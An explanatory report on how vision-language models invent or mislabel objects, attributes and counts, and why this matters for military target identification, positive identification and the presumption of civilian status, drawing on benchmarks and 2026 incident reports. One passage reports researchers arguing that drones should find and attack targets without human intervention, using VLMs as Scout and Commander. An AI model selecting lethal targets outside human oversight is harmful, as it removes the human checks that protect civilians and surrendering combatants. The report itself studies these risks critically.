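# Object and attribute hallucination in vision-language models as a hazard in identifying military targets

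## How a vision-language model reads an image, and what identifying a target requires

A vision-language model (VLM) is an AI system that takes images and text as input and answers in text. Suppose a drone photographs a man walking along a road with a folded camera tripod on his shoulder. An analyst asks a VLM what the man is carrying, and it answers that he is carrying a rifle. The answer includes no qualifier such as "possibly" and reads as it would if the rifle were real. The model has misidentified a real object, and the mistake makes an unarmed man look armed. VLMs also report weapons, people and vehicles that are not in the image, an error researchers call object hallucination.

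The man with the tripod is an invented example, but researchers already try VLMs on similar tasks. In *Synthesizing the Kill Chain*, Barkley, George and Barati Farimani (2026) tested whether VLMs small enough to run aboard a drone could tell tanks from excavators and working tanks from wrecks. The harm a false report could do depends on how the model produces it and what part the report plays in a decision to attack.

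### From pixels to a sentence

According to *LRCP* (2026), a paper on making VLMs more efficient to run, most current large VLMs consist of an image encoder, a connector and a language model. This description fits openly released models best, because companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic publish little about how their models are built.

A vision-language model first runs an image encoder, which turns the picture into a list of vectors, or long rows of numbers. The encoder is typically a transformer, the type of neural network that also underlies language models. The survey *Towards Efficient Large Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls the vectors patch features, because the encoder divides the picture into small squares, or patches, and computes features for them. The encoder's output contains no labels such as "tripod" or "rifle", only numbers that tend to be similar for things that look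 similar.

A small object covers few patches. If a patch is 14 pixels wide and the man in the drone picture is 40 pixels tall, he fills a column of about three patches, and the tripod shares them with his arm, his back and the road. In *Zero-Shot Scene Understanding for Automatic Target Recognition Using Large Vision-Language Models*, Ranasinghe, VS and colleagues (2025), at Johns Hopkins University and the US Army's research laboratory, found that VLMs sometimes failed to recognise an object because it was small relative to the whole image.

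The connector is a small network that converts the encoder's vectors into the format the language model uses for text. A language model represents text as tokens (words or fragments of words), each with its own vector, and the encoder's vectors usually have a different length. The connector can be a single linear layer, though *Vision Inference Former* (2026) also lists more elaborate designs. The language model then takes in the converted image tokens and the text tokens as one sequence. Processing image tokens takes computing time, so some developers also reduce their number; *Attention-Free and Lightweight Token Reduction for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) proposes one method. The language model never receives the pixels, so if the encoder missed the tripod's three legs, or a later step discarded them, it cannot recover them.

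Then the language model writes the answer, one token at a time. *LRCP* gives the probability of a complete answer as

$$p(Y \mid V, T) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} p(y_j \mid V, T, y_1, \ldots, y_{j-1})$$

where V stands for the image tokens, T for the question and Y for an answer of L tokens. In words: take the probability of the first token given the image and the question, multiply it by the probability of the second token given all that and the first token, and carry on to the end.

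Suppose the model has written "The man is carrying a" about the man on the road and needs another token. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. In this invented example, "rifle" gets 0.48, "tripod" gets 0.41, and "pole", "shovel" and thousands of others share 0.11. *From Pixels to Prompts* (2026), an overview of VLMs, describes two ways to proceed. The software can always take the most probable token, which here is "rifle", or it can draw one at random according to the probabilities, which gives "rifle" in about 48 runs out of 100. With either method, when the output is "rifle", the analyst reads an unqualified statement that the man is carrying a rifle, with no sign that "tripod" had a probability of 0.41. A model can write "possibly a rifle", but it selects "possibly" the same way it selects any other token, and nothing in the procedure forces that word to appear when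 two candidates have similar probabilities.

The model then adds the chosen word to its input. Every later token depends on "rifle" as well as on the image, so the model becomes more likely to go on to call the man a fighter. In the standard design, the encoder runs only once, before the writing starts, so it doesn't examine the doubtful patches more closely unless someone crops the picture and submits it again.

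Training influences which words a vision-language model produces. According to the *ZAYA1-VL-8B Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, developers typically start from an encoder that already works, attach a new connector, and train the connector alongside the language model. The model learns to predict the next text token, and developers score it only on text tokens, using image tokens as input. Training therefore rewards using the image only as far as it helps predict the right words. The preceding words often make the next one easy to guess, and this expectation from the words alone is called the language prior.

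### What a detector returns instead

Automatic target recognition, the military term for software that finds and labels targets in sensor data, has traditionally relied on detectors. A detector returns a list rather than sentences. Each entry has a box around part of the image, a label, and a score between 0 and 1. For the man on the road, the list might include "person, 0.93" and "rifle, 0.37".

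The operator sets the minimum score a detection needs to be kept. Barkley and colleagues set it at 0.6 for Grounding DINO, a detector that searches for whatever a text prompt names. That threshold would remove the rifle, which scored 0.37, from the list, while a threshold of 0.3 would keep it. The threshold gives the operator crude but visible control over how many false weapons to accept in order to miss fewer real ones. An ordinary VLM answer doesn't include such a score.

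A detector can give a high confidence score to the wrong object. In clips that Barkley and colleagues selected to show this, Grounding DINO searched for "military tank" and drew high-confidence boxes around excavators and army trucks. The team attributed the errors to features these vehicles share with tanks, such as an excavator's tracks and turret-like cab. Ranasinghe and colleagues tested unfamiliar vehicles and found that their detector, YOLO-World, could draw a box around one even when given the wrong label to search for, but its confidence in the label fell to hundredths or thousandths. The VLMs of the time could often name an unfamiliar vehicle, but the team judged them unable to place a box around it.

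Both teams responded by chaining the two systems, so that the detector proposes candidates and a VLM names or rejects them. This makes good use of each, but it changes the form in which uncertainty reaches the operator, because the final answer now comes from the VLM, as text. One of the prompts that Ranasinghe and colleagues used was "Name the specific vehicle with a single response," and a one-word answer leaves no room for a second candidate. Another of their prompts left some room for doubt by offering a list of labels that included "novel" for anything that fitted none of the others.

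### The judgments inside target identification

"Identifying a target" sounds like one act, but it bundles together several judgments.

| Judgment | The man on the road | A vehicle in a field |
|---|---|---|
| Presence | Is anyone there? | Is there a vehicle under the netting? |
| Identity | Is that a rifle or a tripod? | Is it a tank or an excavator? |
| Number | Is he alone? | How many vehicles are there? |
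| State | Is he armed? Is he surrendering? | Does it work, or is it a wreck? |
| Lawfulness | Is he a combatant, or a civilian taking part in the fighting? | Is it a military objective? |

A VLM can attempt every question in the table from the image alone, except lawfulness, and researchers have already tested VLMs on several of them. Barkley and colleagues tested identity at two levels of detail: whether a vehicle was a tank at all, and whether an armoured vehicle was a main battle tank or a lighter infantry fighting vehicle. They tested state by asking whether a tank was operational or destroyed. A VLM has most to offer over a plain detector in judging state, because a detector may draw an accurate box around a tank without indicating that the tank is on fire.

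The number of people counted near a target can change who decides whether to attack it. Under the US Joint Staff's *No-Strike and the Collateral Damage Estimation Methodology* (2015), commanders estimate civilian casualties before an attack. If the estimate exceeds a set threshold, the target normally goes to the Secretary of Defense or the President for review. Analysts have other sources for such estimates, but a model's report of two people in a courtyard where there are nine could still mislead them.

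Barkley and colleagues used VLMs to choose targets as well as describe them. In one experiment, a VLM in the role of "Scout" looked at images of three objectives and wrote a short report on each. A second run of a VLM, the "Commander", read the reports without seeing the images and chose which objective to attack with a single anti-tank drone. If the Scout had written "operational tank" about a wreck, the Commander could not have noticed the error. The images came from a video game and no weapon was involved, but Barkley and colleagues have real munitions in mind and argue that drones need enough autonomy on board to find and attack targets without human intervention.

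The experiment's prompt told the Commander that all three objectives were enemy, so the model only had to rank them, not judge whether they were lawful targets. That simplification is sensible for a test of tactical reasoning, but lawfulness is the hardest judgment to make from an image.

The main treaty on the subject is *Additional Protocol I of 1977* (1977), a supplement to the Geneva Conventions published by the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC). To count as a military objective under the treaty, an object must make an effective contribution to military action through its nature, location, purpose or use, and destroying or capturing it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. A tank in service usually qualifies by its nature, but a house may qualify because of what someone is doing inside it, which a photograph of the roof will not show.

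A visible weapon is evidence that a person is a lawful target, but it is not conclusive. The Protocol makes it important evidence, since combatants who cannot otherwise distinguish themselves from civilians must at least carry their arms openly during an engagement. But the Protocol also allows civil defence workers to carry light personal weapons to keep order or defend themselves, and it forbids attacks on a soldier who is clearly surrendering, whether or not he has a rifle. So even if the man on the road had been carrying a rifle, correctly identifying it would not have been enough to determine whether anyone could lawfully attack him.

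### Positive identification, verification and doubt

Together, these judgments must meet a standard that armed forces call positive identification. NATO's *Allied Joint Doctrine for Joint Targeting* (2021) defines this as recognition, based on observing and analysing a target's characteristics, that provides "reasonable certainty that a functionally and geospatially defined entity is a valid military objective". That is, the attacker knows what the thing does and where it is, and is reasonably sure that it is a lawful target. The definition puts no percentage on "reasonable certainty". The US Joint Staff has a very similar definition and leaves each combatant command to set its own procedures and requirements, so the weight given to a VLM's report could differ from one theatre of war to another.

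The definition lists several routes to recognition: sight, electronic signals, systems that distinguish friend from foe, and biometric data. A VLM's sentence about a drone image falls under sight. It is evidence of the target's function, while other instruments establish its location. On a fair reading, then, "a man carrying a rifle" is one input to positive identification and is not enough on its own. The doctrine's procedures do not cover close combat or restrict self-defence, so soldiers who believe the man is about to shoot at them are working under other rules.

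The military standard is based on two rules of Additional Protocol I. Article 57 requires those who plan or decide upon an attack to "do everything feasible to verify" that its objectives are neither civilians nor civilian objects. NATO explains "feasible" as what is practicable or practically possible in the circumstances, using all the information reasonably available. The duty falls on the people who plan and decide, whatever software they consult. After the decision, they must still cancel or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the objective is not a military one. For example, they must stop the attack if a later frame shows the man setting up a camera on the supposed rifle.

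If doubt remains after the checking about whether a person is a civilian, Article 50 requires the attacker to treat that person as one. Article 52 makes a similar presumption for houses, schools, places of worship and other objects that normally serve civilian purposes. Both presumptions apply only when someone is in doubt, and the form of a VLM's answer can affect whether an analyst has any doubt. Scores such as "rifle 0.48, tripod 0.41" would give the analyst an obvious reason to hesitate, but the sentence "the man is carrying a rifle" shows none of that uncertainty, so the analyst has to find a reason for doubt elsewhere.

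The United States has signed but not ratified the Protocol, and for years it rejected the presumption. In a reservation to the 2021 NATO doctrine, it objected that such a rule might demand more certainty than combat allows. An earlier version of the Pentagon's Law of War Manual also said that fighters might exploit the presumption by mixing with civilians. The Pentagon changed its position in 2023. The Lieber Institute's *2023 DoD Manual Revision* reports that the Manual now tells commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. A VLM's report of a rifle counts as such information, so a false report can help displace the presumption if a commander accepts it. But the Manual also asks for good-faith judgment, and a commander who knows that the model often mistakes harmless objects for weapons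 has grounds to discount its reports.

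## Invented objects, wrong attributes and wrong counts: what counts as hallucination

A sentence such as "Two armed men are loading a launcher beside the mosque" contains several claims about an image, and any one of them can be false while the others are true. There may be three men, they may have no weapons, the launcher may be a drainpipe, or the mosque may be on the far side of a wide road. Researchers call most of these errors hallucinations, but their definitions vary. A published hallucination rate is of little use to someone choosing targets unless they know which errors it includes.

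### Four kinds of false claim

*Toward More Reliable Artificial Intelligence* (Sanogo and Ardiccioni, 2025) lists four forms of hallucination: nonexistent objects, wrong visual properties, invented spatial relationships and wrong counts. Each form corresponds to a type of claim, so it can be defined exactly.

| Error | Form of the claim | What the image shows | What the model reports |
|---|---|---|---|
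| Object hallucination | There is an X | An empty trench | A machine gun in the trench |
| Attribute hallucination | This X has property P | A burnt-out tank | An operational tank |
| Count error | There are n Xs | A truck with two launch tubes | A truck with four launch tubes |
| Relation error | X stands in relation R to Y | A mortar outside a school's wall | A mortar in the school's yard |

If the model reports launch tubes where there are none, the error is an object hallucination, not a count error. The relation error in the table misplaces the mortar by only a few metres, but that could make the school look like a lawful target, because under Additional Protocol I a school can become a military objective through its use.

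Rani, Rawte and colleagues (2024), who studied VLM errors on news photographs, defined hallucination in captions to also include leaving out important parts of the image. Failing to mention a child in the yard can be as deadly as inventing a mortar there, but a model can make fewer errors of one kind while making more of the other, so it is clearer to call the omission a miss and keep "hallucination" for false claims.

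Even with clear definitions, one mistake can fit several categories. Describing the man with the tripod as carrying a rifle gives a real object the wrong name, while describing him as armed gives him an attribute he lacks, but both descriptions make the same mistake about the picture. Sanogo and Ardiccioni also describe a common division into "perceptual" hallucinations, which are claims about content that is not in the image, and "semantic" ones, which are wrong attributes, relationships or interpretations of visible content. An unarmed man reported as armed could fit either category, since the weapon is absent but the man is visible.

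Rani and colleagues ran into this problem. Four annotators worked through 2,000 examples and settled on eight categories, including wrong counts, misread text and wrong locations. Some examples fitted two or more categories, which confused the annotators. The models tested date from 2023, so the study is weak evidence of how often current models err, but better models don't remove the ambiguity about which category an error belongs to.

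All these definitions assume that the model received an image. A confident description of an image that the model never received is called a mirage, and it needs separate treatment.

### Why "armed", "hostile" and "operational" matter

In target identification, a wrong attribute can matter more than an invented object. The reverse is usually true in everyday image captioning, where calling a red car blue is a smaller mistake than describing a car on an empty road. If a model hallucinates a tank in an empty field, an attack on it would waste a missile and, if nobody is nearby, hit only soil. But if the model wrongly labels a farmer carrying a spade as armed, an attack could kill him, because he really is at the target position.

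A second sensor is also more likely to expose the invented tank than the farmer mistaken for an armed man. A thermal camera would show no vehicle in the field, but it would show a warm body where the model reported the armed man. A hurried analyst could take that as support for the whole report, even though it confirms only that a person is there.

An image can settle some of these attributes better than others. "Armed" usually depends on something visible, though a coat can hide a pistol. "Operational" is harder to judge, because a tank with an undamaged hull may have an engine that doesn't run. Barkley and colleagues could ask VLMs to tell working tanks from destroyed ones because destruction often leaves visible marks, such as a missing turret. Mistaking a wreck for a working tank could endanger people who have gathered around it to recover bodies or strip parts. Attacking the wreck would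 also normally bring no definite military advantage, which the Protocol requires.

"Hostile" describes a person's allegiance or intentions, and neither is visible. A photograph can show a man aiming a rifle at a checkpoint, and an analyst can reasonably infer hostility from that. If a model writes "hostile" about a man standing beside a truck, an evaluator would struggle to score the word as true or false, because the answer includes no visible fact to check against the picture. The error could still be fatal, because the word "hostile" could hide that a soldier is clearly surrendering and so has the Protocol's protection. An analyst could at least check the model's claims if it were asked to describe the man's hands, what he is holding and where he is pointing it.

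False attributes can also endanger the attacker's own side. A patrol may approach without taking cover if it relies on a report that wrongly describes men as unarmed or a tank as destroyed.

### Where misclassification ends and hallucination begins

Misclassification means giving a real, visible object the wrong name, whereas object hallucination means naming an object that isn't there. An analyst can tell them apart by checking the part of the image the label refers to.

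Calling an excavator a tank is a misclassification, because the machine is real but has the wrong label. Under a very literal definition, it could also count as an object hallucination, since there is no tank in the picture. Detectors make this kind of mistake too, as Barkley and colleagues' did with excavators, and gun detectors in schools have raised alarms over harmless objects.

A shadow reported as a rifle is harder to classify. Suppose a man is walking in low sun, the shadow of a fence post falls across his chest as a thin dark bar, and the model reports a rifle. For targeting, it makes more sense to count an error as misnaming only if there was a physical object to misname. A soldier who reached the man would find nothing on his chest, so this is an object hallucination. Someone trying to repair the model might prefer to say that it misnamed a shadow, because the dark bar is in the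 image and explains where the error came from.

If one end of a pipe sticks out from under a tarpaulin and the model reports a rocket launcher, it has misclassified a real object. If it also describes a truck carrying the launcher, but the tarpaulin covers only a stack of pipes, it has also invented an object.

The picture alone can't show what is under the tarpaulin. If soldiers lift it and find a launcher, the report was true, but the visible tube was not enough evidence for such a firm statement. An evaluator who scores only truth would mark the report correct, while one interested in visual grounding, meaning how far an answer depends on what the image shows, would still find fault with it. Both would accept "a tube, possibly part of a launcher".

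### The EyeQ review of 433 false positives

Few studies have checked each of a model's false reports to see which stemmed from a real object. *EyeQ* (Lee, Choi and colleagues, 2026) did so with very poor images. The team photographed the eyes of ten people with a smartphone and asked VLMs to describe the surroundings from the reflection on the cornea, the clear, curved front of the eye. Even with a 48-megapixel camera, the usable part of a photograph was typically only 150 to 300 pixels across, so the team enlarged and sharpened it with software and gave the models both the original and the enhanced version.

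The participants sat at an office desk, did small tasks in a kitchen and walked around a campus. For each scene, the team had a list of 12 objects that were present. The detailed results are for Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which found the most objects of the three Gemini models tested. A language model, GPT-4.1, compared Gemini's answers with the lists. Two researchers checked the scoring and then compared every false positive with the images. They called it a misclassification if they found visual evidence of a real object that Gemini had misnamed, and a hallucination if they found none.

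| Scene | False positives | Misclassifications | Hallucinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Office | 213 | 141 (66.2%) | 72 |
| Kitchen | 186 | 129 (69.4%) | 57 |
| Campus | 34 | 23 (67.6%) | 11 |
| Total | 433 | 293 (67.7%) | 140 (32.3%) |

Many of the misclassifications are easy to understand. In the kitchen, Gemini 3 Flash reported a "monitor" in 86% of trials, usually because of a lit window or the bright inside of an open fridge. At this resolution, a bright rectangle could be any of several things. The model also reported a "desk" in 82% of trials, where the reflection showed a cutting board and a countertop.

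The other 140 reports did not correspond to any identifiable object. In the office, the model most often invented a "person", which it reported 27 times in 80 trials although nobody was there. For target identification, this is the most worrying result in the study. In the kitchen, the model reported a keyboard 23 times, along with computer mice, lamps and laptops.

Lee and colleagues think some of the objects the model invented in the kitchen began as misclassifications. The model worked through the images in batches. With each new batch it received a written summary of its earlier findings but not the earlier images, so it couldn't go back and correct a mistake. Once it had called a window a monitor, the summary suggested an office, and the model went on to report other things that offices contain. Barkley and colleagues' Commander had a similar weakness, because it had only the Scout's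 written reports. A military system built this way might call a shed a barracks and then report soldiers around it.

The team also tried adding one true sentence to the prompt, such as "The user is in a kitchen". Misclassifications fell from 293 to 150 and hallucinations from 140 to 60. The model no longer reported keyboards in the kitchen, but the object it most often invented there was now a microwave. The remaining errors could be harder to catch, because an analyst would probably be less likely to question a microwave in a kitchen than a keyboard. Lee and colleagues doubt that the hint simply encouraged plausible guesses, because the model still never reported the fork in the kitchen or the grass on campus, though both were there.

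The two-thirds share applies to one model and one unusual kind of image. It may also be somewhat high, because a blurred reflection contains many bright and dark patches, and a reviewer looking for one that could explain the word "monitor" has a good chance of finding it. The model's instructions also allowed it to list tentative objects, so some of the 433 may have been guesses rather than firm claims. The share could be quite different on a sharp photograph, which has fewer ambiguous patches.

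Lee and colleagues consider the distinction between misclassified and invented objects important because the two errors call for different remedies. If the model misclassified an object, the camera captured something useful, so a sharper image or further training might correct the name. The distinction helps a developer decide what to work on, but it helps an analyst less, because "a person by the window" reads the same whether the model misread a coat stand or invented the person. To tell which error occurred, the analyst has to ask where the object is and look at that part of the image. A closer picture may identify whatever is there, and the analyst can reject the claim if the spot is empty.

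Whether an error is called a hallucination or a misclassification is a poor guide to how much harm it could do. If a model mistakes an excavator for a tank, a strike could kill a driver inside, even though "misclassification" sounds milder than "hallucination".

### The dispute over the word "hallucination"

Some researchers object to the word "hallucination". In psychiatry it means a perception with no outside stimulus, so it can suggest that a model has experiences, and critics add that it trivialises an illness. The usual alternative is "confabulation", the clinical word for false statements made without intent to deceive, often to fill gaps in memory. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology used it in its 2024 guidance on the risks of generative AI. The term suits fluent text that covers a gap in the evidence, but it too comes from medicine, and it concerns memory, whereas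 a VLM has the image as input while it writes. Psychologists also use "illusion" for the misperception of something real, which is close to misclassification, yet Rani and colleagues list "visual illusion" as a type of hallucination. Most papers on VLMs still use "hallucination", and evaluators who chose another word would still have to decide how to treat hard cases, such as a shadow that a model calls a rifle.

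### Two military events that were not visual hallucinations

Journalists often use "hallucination" for any false output from an AI system. TechSpot's *An AI hallucination nearly started a war between the US and China* uses it for an error about a ship's cargo. CNN's *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report* (Lillis and Cohen, 2026) revealed the error in September. An intelligence report that circulated in the US military that spring, during the war with Iran, said that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components of a nuclear weapons programme.

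*AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports* (Schuler, 2026) recounts the events as four anonymous sources described them to CNN. A Special Operations Command analyst queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the result into a standard intelligence report, and the familiar format apparently made it look reliable. Aircraft were already airborne and armed personnel were preparing to board when officials examined the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

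As described, the chatbot was working from written intelligence, not a photograph of the ship, so the episode is not evidence of how often VLMs misread images. The type of error is also uncertain, because CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying. The chatbot may have misnamed real machine parts or invented the cargo. The Pentagon did not respond to CNN's questions. If the sources are right, the episode shows that a chatbot's false statement can get as far as an armed operation, and that people can still catch it by going back to the evidence. The same could happen to a false statement about an image, because it is also just text once it is in a standard report.

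The strike on the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran, is a different case. A Tomahawk cruise missile hit the school on 28 February 2026, the first day of the war. *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) reports at least 168 deaths, citing UN and Iranian officials; a UN mission later reported 157. The school stood less than 100 yards from a naval base of Iran's Revolutionary Guards. Amnesty International found from satellite images that the building had been inside the base's perimeter until a wall appeared between 2013 and 2016.

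Press accounts mostly describe a failure to update records. According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which draws on the *Los Angeles Times*, an analyst noticed in 2019 that the site had changed, but recorded this in a tool that wasn't linked to the official target database. The database still listed it as a military facility, and the imagery in use was seven years old.

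The same accounts also criticise how people used AI. The US military was using Palantir's Maven Smart System, a targeting and intelligence platform. 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese account of US press reports, says that some staff at US Central Command expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent intelligence. Palantir answered that it was not responsible for the underlying data or for finding flaws in it. The headline of IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) mentions only AI, but the article's summary lists reliance on AI as one cause alongside outdated intelligence and cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm.

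AI's exact role in the Minab strike remains unsettled. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) relays a Bloomberg report that Maven recommended the school site as a target, and notes that the Pentagon's inquiry was still unpublished in October. If Maven did recommend the site, it could have passed on an old database entry without examining any image. None of these accounts describes a model misidentifying the school as a naval building in an image, so Minab is not a known case of visual hallucination, though the inquiry's findings could change that.

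The accounts do support a warning about misplaced trust, since some staff apparently relied on Maven for a check that its maker says was outside its function. A more recent picture might have helped. According to 凤凰网, commercial satellite images from 2018 already showed brightly coloured walls and a football pitch, which a person or a VLM might have recognised as signs of a school.

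## Measuring hallucination, and what an error rate means for false targets

To measure hallucination, researchers need a record of what each test image contains and a rule for comparing the model's words with that record. Some rules apply to free descriptions and others to yes/no answers, and the choice can greatly change the result. Even with a well-measured rate, a commander can't work out from that rate alone how many of the people a system marks as armed really are armed, because the answer also depends on how many of the people it examines are armed.

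### CHAIR: counting invented objects in captions

The first widely used measure is older than chatbots that accept images. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, studied models that wrote one-sentence captions for photographs. Their measure, CHAIR (Caption Hallucination Assessment with Image Relevance), comes in two versions, one for objects and one for sentences:

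$$\text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{mentioned objects that are not in the image}}{\text{all mentioned objects}}$$

$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{sentences that mention such an object}}{\text{all sentences}}$$

In one of their examples, a model wrote "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench", but the photograph showed no bench. The caption mentions a person, a phone and a bench, so the object version gives 1/3. The sentence version gives 1, because the only sentence contains an invented object. If the model then writes nine more captions, each naming three objects that are all present, the one invented bench gives 1/30, or 3.3%, on the object version and 1/10, or 10%, on the sentence version.

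Rohrbach and colleagues wanted a new measure because the usual caption scores, which compare a model's wording with captions written by people, did not reliably penalise invented objects. CIDEr, one of these scores, gave 0.87 to the caption with the false bench and 0.54 to another that mentioned only the woman and the phone. On a standard set of test photographs, between 7.4% and 17.7% of captions contained an invented object, depending on the model.

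The photographs came from MSCOCO, a collection of everyday scenes in which people have labelled 80 kinds of object. CHAIR maps words to these 80 kinds ("player" becomes "person") and ignores all other objects. The list includes knives and trucks but no guns or tanks, so a caption that invented a rocket launcher but got everything else right would have a CHAIR score of zero.

The score also changes with the wording of the request. Li, Du and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluating Object Hallucination in Large Vision-Language Models*, asked LLaVA, an early open VLM, for "a short caption" of a set of images and then for "a brief description". The descriptions were about 40% longer than the captions, and the share of invented objects rose from 10.5% to 18.8%.

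Another problem is that a caption can mention an object without claiming it is there, as in "No cars are visible". Hsu, Kirtane and Huang (2026), in *Not Every Mention Is a Claim*, collected 25,497 object mentions from the captions of five open VLMs and separated the claims from the rest. CHAIR counted about half of the mentions that were not claims as hallucinations, including hedged ones such as "possibly a remote control". A developer could therefore improve a model's score by training it to hedge less, without reducing its false claims. That would make the model worse for target identification, because "possibly a rifle" gives an analyst a reason to look again.

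When Hsu and colleagues counted only real claims, LLaVA-1.5-7B, a 2023 model, had invented 28.2% of the objects it asserted. Four newer open models invented between 5.7% and 8.9%. That is a large improvement, but it still means one invented object in every 11 to 18 asserted, on everyday photographs with familiar contents.

### POPE: asking about objects that are not there

Li and colleagues proposed asking the model directly, with questions such as "Is there a car in the image?" Their test, POPE (Polling-based Object Probing Evaluation), has six questions for each of 500 MSCOCO photographs, three about objects that are present and three about objects that are absent. The test has three versions, which differ only in which absent objects they ask about.

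Take an invented photograph of a man at a dining table with a cup. Every version asks about the man, the table and the cup, and then adds three absent objects:

| Version | Source of the absent objects | Possible choices |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any of the 80 kinds missing from the image | Zebra, surfboard, toilet |
| Popular | The most common kinds in the whole collection | Chair, car, book |
| Adversarial | The kinds that most often appear alongside what is present | Chair, fork, bowl |

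Suppose a model takes the adversarial version. It correctly says "yes" to the man, the table and the cup, wrongly says "yes" to the chair and the fork, and correctly says "no" to the bowl. That makes three true positives (TP), two false positives (FP), one true negative (TN) and no false negatives (FN). The usual scores follow from these counts:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{TP+TN}{TP+TN+FP+FN} = \frac{4}{6} = 67\%$$

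$$\text{precision} = \frac{TP}{TP+FP} = \frac{3}{5} = 60\%$$

$$\text{recall} = \frac{TP}{TP+FN} = \frac{3}{3} = 100\%$$

$$\text{false-positive rate} = \frac{FP}{FP+TN} = \frac{2}{3} = 67\%$$

POPE's main score, F1, combines precision P and recall R as 2PR/(P + R), which gives 75% here. It penalises models too little for answering "yes" too readily. A model that answers "yes" to every question has a precision of 50% and a recall of 100%, for an F1 of 67%. In tests by Li and colleagues, MultiModal-GPT answered "yes" to almost every question, and LLaVA did so for at least 95% of the questions in every version of POPE.

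For false targets, the false-positive rate is more informative than F1, and it depends heavily on which absent objects the test includes. In *RePOPE*, Neuhaus and Hein (2025) ran 17 newer open models on the test. One of them, InternVL2.5-26B, was shown the same photographs in every version and falsely reported 60 of 1,500 absent objects in the random version (4%), 229 in the popular version (15%) and 361 in the adversarial version (24%). Asking about rifles in pictures of kitchens would resemble the random version, while asking about them in pictures of men in camouflage jackets carrying tools would be closer to the adversarial version and to drone footage of a battlefield.

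POPE is still in use. *Beyond Logits* (2026), which proposes a way to reduce hallucination, includes a POPE test with more than 20,000 questions from three image collections.

### How wrong labels changed the ranking

POPE uses MSCOCO's labels as ground truth. Neuhaus and Hein had two people re-examine all 500 photographs and agree on whether each object was visible. They found 9.3% of the "yes" labels wrong and another 13.8% ambiguous. One photograph labelled "umbrella" showed someone carrying a kite over their shoulder, an error very like mistaking the tripod for a rifle. The "no" labels were more accurate, with 1.7% wrong and 4.3% ambiguous, often because the original annotators had overlooked a person in the background.

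After the corrections, InternVL2.5-26B fell from first place to tenth by average F1, and the larger InternVL2.5-78B rose from twelfth to second. The larger model said "yes" less often, which had lowered its score under the old labels. POPE had counted 254 of the larger model's "no" answers as misses, but more than two-thirds of these were correct or concerned ambiguous cases. The smaller model had gained from saying "yes" when the image showed only something similar to the object named in the question.

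Label errors matter most when a model makes few mistakes. In the random version, correcting the labels raised the smaller model's false positives from 60 to 111 and the larger model's from 12 to 33. A military test would need very accurate labels to confirm a very low false-positive rate, and such labels would be hard to get from drone images alone. An annotator who sees only the picture may also mistake the tripod for a rifle, and the test would count the model's identical error as correct.

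### AMBER: attributes and relations

POPE tests only whether a model can tell if an object is present. *AMBER* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) added questions about attributes and relations, using 1,004 images chosen to avoid pictures already used in training. Attributes included an object's state, how many of it there were, and what a person or animal was doing. Annotators recorded a true and a false value for each attribute, so a picture of a dog lying down could be paired with the question "Is the dog running?" "Is the tank destroyed?" would be a question of the same kind. The relation questions covered only whether two objects were in direct contact, which would include a man holding a rifle but not a mortar standing just outside a school's wall.

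AMBER's recall is unusual because it describes the questions whose correct answer is "no". A recall of 90% means that the model rejected 90% of the false suggestions and accepted the other 10%. Subtracting recall from 100% therefore gives a rate of false reports:

| Model (2023) | Absent objects accepted | False attributes accepted | False contacts accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.5% | 49.0% | 39.8% |
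| Qwen-VL | 16.5% | 20.8% | 44.6% |
| GPT-4V | 10.4% | 9.4% | 9.7% |

LLaVA-1.5 accepted about half of the false attributes, but a far smaller share of the absent objects. A developer who tested it only with POPE-style questions about objects would have missed this weakness. GPT-4V did much better, but about a quarter of its "no" answers on attributes denied something true.

Wang and colleagues also asked for free descriptions and scored them in several ways. One measure, Cover, is the share of the objects in the image that a description mentions. They added it because a model can lower its CHAIR score by mentioning fewer objects. Only 4.6% of the objects GPT-4V mentioned were invented, but 30.7% of its descriptions contained at least one invented object. Qwen-VL had a slightly higher rate per object, 5.5%, but only 23.6% of its descriptions contained an invention, partly because they mentioned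 fewer of the objects present. An analyst who reads whole reports can therefore encounter false ones much more often than the per-object rate suggests.

### Scores for models from 2025 and 2026

Newer benchmarks are harder, and most do not report a false-positive rate. *Fine-Grained Multi-Image Object Hallucination Benchmark* (Min, Kim and colleagues, 2026) tested 29 models by giving them several photographs at once and asking, for example, which one contained exactly three zebras. The models averaged 36.1% correct. Two models from 2025, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5, scored 64.4% and 63.1%.

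These scores measure accuracy, and a wrong answer could be an invented zebra, a missed zebra or the right animal in the wrong picture, so GPT-5's 63.1% does not mean that it hallucinated in the other 36.9% of cases. GPT-5 scored 78.4% on questions about whether an object was present, 57.8% on attributes and 49.1% on counts. It handled misleading scenes fairly well, answering 88.6% of presence questions correctly when the object was absent but would have been expected in the image. With eight images, its score on presence fell to 55.3%. In a separate comparison, the models tested did better when Min and colleagues asked about each image on its own and combined the answers than when the models received all the images together. Someone searching a batch of drone frames for a launcher would probably do well to submit them one at a time.

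Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Unified Hallucination Fuzzing for Multimodal Large Language Models*, do report a hallucination rate. Their set of 2,170 questions, UniHall, covers false facts and misleading instructions as well as images, so its overall figures mix errors that have little to do with vision. The columns on objects are the most relevant:

| Model | Existence | Attributes | Relations |
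|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 14.0% | 21.1% | 31.5% |
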